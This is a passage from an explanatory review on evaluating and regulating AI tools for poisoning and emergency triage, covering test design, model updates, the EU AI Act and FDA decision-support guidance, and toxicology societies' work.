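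To test how a model affects nurses' decisions, researchers can ask nurses to rate a simulated patient, show them the model's rating, and let them change their minds. Suppose a nurse rates 85 of 100 patients correctly alone. The model rates 90 correctly, including 11 of the nurse's 15 mistakes, but gets 6 wrong that the nurse had right. If the nurse accepts 7 of the 11 corrections and abandons 4 of the 6 correct ratings, the two together get 88 right. Despite that gain of three, patients would be worse off overall if the four new mistakes involved overdoses and the seven corrections involved sprained ankles. A study should therefore report how many mistakes the model corrected, how many it introduced, and which patients were affected.

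The same model can rate a patient differently on a second run, as in the German triage study, or after a reassuring remark from a relative, as in the ChatGPT Health study. Testers should therefore run each case many times, in several wordings, and score the worst answer as well as the average. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a case in 5% of runs, researchers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which a computer can do overnight.

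A model that errs on each case in one run out of 20 has the same 95% accuracy as a model that always errs on the same 5 cases out of 100, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The second is easier to manage, because staff can learn which patients it gets wrong. However, a stable answer is not necessarily right, as the causality test of Gemini 2.5 Flash showed.

Public test cases, such as those in the triage handbook or the Spanish licensing exams, may be in a model's training text. Researchers can guard against this by writing new cases after the model's release, or by changing a fact in a published case so that the published answer becomes wrong. They also have to keep these cases private, because a company that stores its users' text might train a later model on them.

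**New street drugs.** The illicit drug supply is changing at "unprecedented speed", according to ACMT (2026). ACMT's *2026 Conference Program* (2026) includes a panel on medetomidine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with opioids, and two research talks about its effects and how long it stays in the body. Naloxone does not reverse its effects. DeToxR, the Munich model, can report only 14 classes of drug, so it cannot identify a drug that belongs to none of them.

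Researchers could simulate the arrival of a new drug by excluding all patients who took cathinones from the training data, then testing the model on those patients. A useful model would flag these cases as unfamiliar, and it would be dangerous if the model confidently attributed them to benzodiazepines instead.

Companies update their models after approval, sometimes without the user noticing, but a hospital needs a tool for years. The hospital can keep a private set of cases and test each new version on them before accepting it. It has to compare the versions case by case, because if both get 276 of 300 cases right, the new one may have corrected 12 old mistakes and made 12 new ones. Someone should read the 12 new mistakes before the hospital switches. The FDA can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so that updates within the plan do not each need a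 new application.

### Should hospitals wait?

The case for acting now is that many hospitals have no toxicologist to consult. In a 2025 test of antidote choice by Özer and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with a toxicologist much more often than junior doctors did. If that holds for real patients, each year of delay leaves some of them without the right treatment. This is a better argument than the estimate, cited by Yong and colleagues, that poisonings and chemical exposures killed 2 million people in 2019. That figure includes deaths from long-term exposure, which no emergency tool would prevent, so it greatly overstates what such tools could achieve.

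The argument for waiting is that nobody has measured how poisoned patients fare when their doctors use such a tool. A persuasive wrong answer could lead a doctor to replace a correct decision with a harmful one, and a hospital that depends on the tool will find it hard to remove.

As a rough calculation, suppose doctors working alone make a dangerous mistake with 8 of every 100 poisoned patients, and the tool prevents 4 of those mistakes. The tool then does harm overall only if it misleads the doctors about more than 4 of the other 92 patients, or 4.3%. A test on 25 cases can't rule that out, even if the tool misleads no one, but a test on about 70 can. At a better hospital, where doctors make a dangerous mistake with 2 patients in 100, the tool prevents 1 mistake and the limit falls to about 1%. Ruling out a higher rate of harm there takes nearly 300 cases in which the tool misleads no one.

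These figures assume that all mistakes are equally harmful, that the test cases resemble real ones, and that the tool would prevent half of the doctors' mistakes, which is unproven. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The worse the existing care, the less evidence a hospital needs to conclude that a tool would probably help. A teaching hospital with its own toxicologist has good reason to wait longer than a small hospital where a junior doctor works alone at night.

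But in much of the world that junior doctor can phone a poison centre, so the fair comparison is with that call. The argument against delay is strongest in countries that have no poison centre. Yong and colleagues point out that slow connections and high costs may keep the tools out of those countries, and that a model trained mainly on urban hospitals may do worse where people are poisoned by different things. They also warn that simpler methods sometimes perform better. In one study of seizures after tramadol poisoning, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.77 and the machine-learning model it was compared with scored 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

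Hospitals could introduce the tool in stages before the evidence is perfect, starting with suggestions that do little harm when wrong, such as a prompt to order a paracetamol test or ring the poison centre. Suggestions that lead to less care, such as sending a child home or leaving out an antidote, should wait for the 300 cases. If a health service can't supply every hospital at the same time, it can draw lots for the order and use the hospitals still waiting as the comparison group.

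### European law

Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, technical documentation, human oversight and registration.

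Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. European law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

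Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk. So is one that listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker judge how severe the case is, even though a person makes the decision. A program that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not high-risk. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service is also high-risk, and a similar chatbot for a poison centre would probably be treated the same way. It is less clear whether a system that handles ordinary calls to a poison centre would be high-risk, because the draft's definition of an emergency call comes from telecommunications law, which is written for services such as the 112 line.

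Many triage tools will also be medical devices, and it is unclear when the high-risk rules will apply to those. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), interprets the draft as applying both sets of high-risk rules at once, which would mean December 2027. One sentence of the draft supports that interpretation. Another applies Annex III to triage systems that are not medical devices, which suggests that devices have until August 2028. The draft is not binding, and the Commission took comments on it until 23 July.

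A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore sell a triage tool to private hospitals in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it changed the design significantly. A tool built on a language model might undergo such a change soon, but the rule still gives companies a reason to postpone improvements.

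### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision. And the professional must be able to review the reasons for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

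The FDA's guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency applies these criteria. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the last one, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasons for its advice. In one of the guidance's examples, software that uses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of digoxin to judge the likelihood of poisoning, and then indicates the antidote, is a device. So is software that raises an alarm for sepsis, or that advises whether to move a stroke patient to a major centre.

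Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still has not defined "time-critical". In the guidance's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or stroke at some future time may escape enforcement, but software that predicts one within 24 hours does not. By that measure, the eight-hour window for acetylcysteine should count as time-critical.

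The table compares how the two systems would treat several tools. "Probably" marks the cases that neither document's examples settle.

| Tool | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk | Probably a device |
| Tells a doctor to give the digoxin antidote | Probably high-risk, as a medical device | Device |
| Transcribes an emergency call | Not high-risk under point 5(d) | Probably not a device |
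| Warns a doctor of a known drug interaction | Probably a medical device | Not a device, if the doctor can check the reasons |
| Tells a parent whether to go to hospital | Probably high-risk, if it works as emergency triage | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |

Both systems pay more attention to tools that recommend something than to tools that only write records, although the Chinese ward-round study found model-written records that could have caused permanent harm. Advice to the public is another weak point. The FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations about their care as a device, but its 2026 guidance deals with tools for professionals. A company that presents its chatbot as a source of general information can also argue that the chatbot was never intended for diagnosis.

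### Guidance on drug-safety work

A program that searches notes for drug reactions for a regulator or drug company does not guide an individual patient's care, so neither point 5(d) nor the FDA's guidance on decision support is aimed at it. In May 2025, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, released a draft report on AI in drug-safety work. Its principles include human oversight, validity, transparency, privacy, fairness and clear accountability, with stricter controls where an error would do more harm. In a 2024 paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency made drug companies responsible for validating and monitoring the models they use to track side effects.

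These principles are broad, so users have to work out the numbers themselves. A model whose findings go straight into a comparison between drugs needs much higher specificity than one whose alerts a pharmacist reads. The user should measure specificity separately for the suspected drug and for the others.

### What toxicology societies have done

The American College of Medical Toxicology (ACMT) started an AI section in 2026. In its newsletter, ACMT invited sceptics and enthusiasts to join and asked what the section should work on, suggesting ethics, decision support and research. At its March meeting, Michael Chary, who led the work on the logic network for toxidromes, and Edward Shin gave a session on the role and promise of AI in medical toxicology.

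The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology (AACT) gave the subject less attention at its October meeting. In the *North American Congress of Clinical Toxicology Annual Meeting Agenda* (2026), the only session with AI in its title is about herbal and dietary supplements, though some research talks and posters may also have involved AI.

Neither programme announces a standard for testing these tools. The societies are well placed to write one, since the AACT and its European counterpart have published joint positions on treatments such as activated charcoal. The ACMT could also assemble a private test set of several hundred dangerous poisonings from its ToxIC registry and offer to run any company's model on it. A single hospital would need years to collect that many cases.
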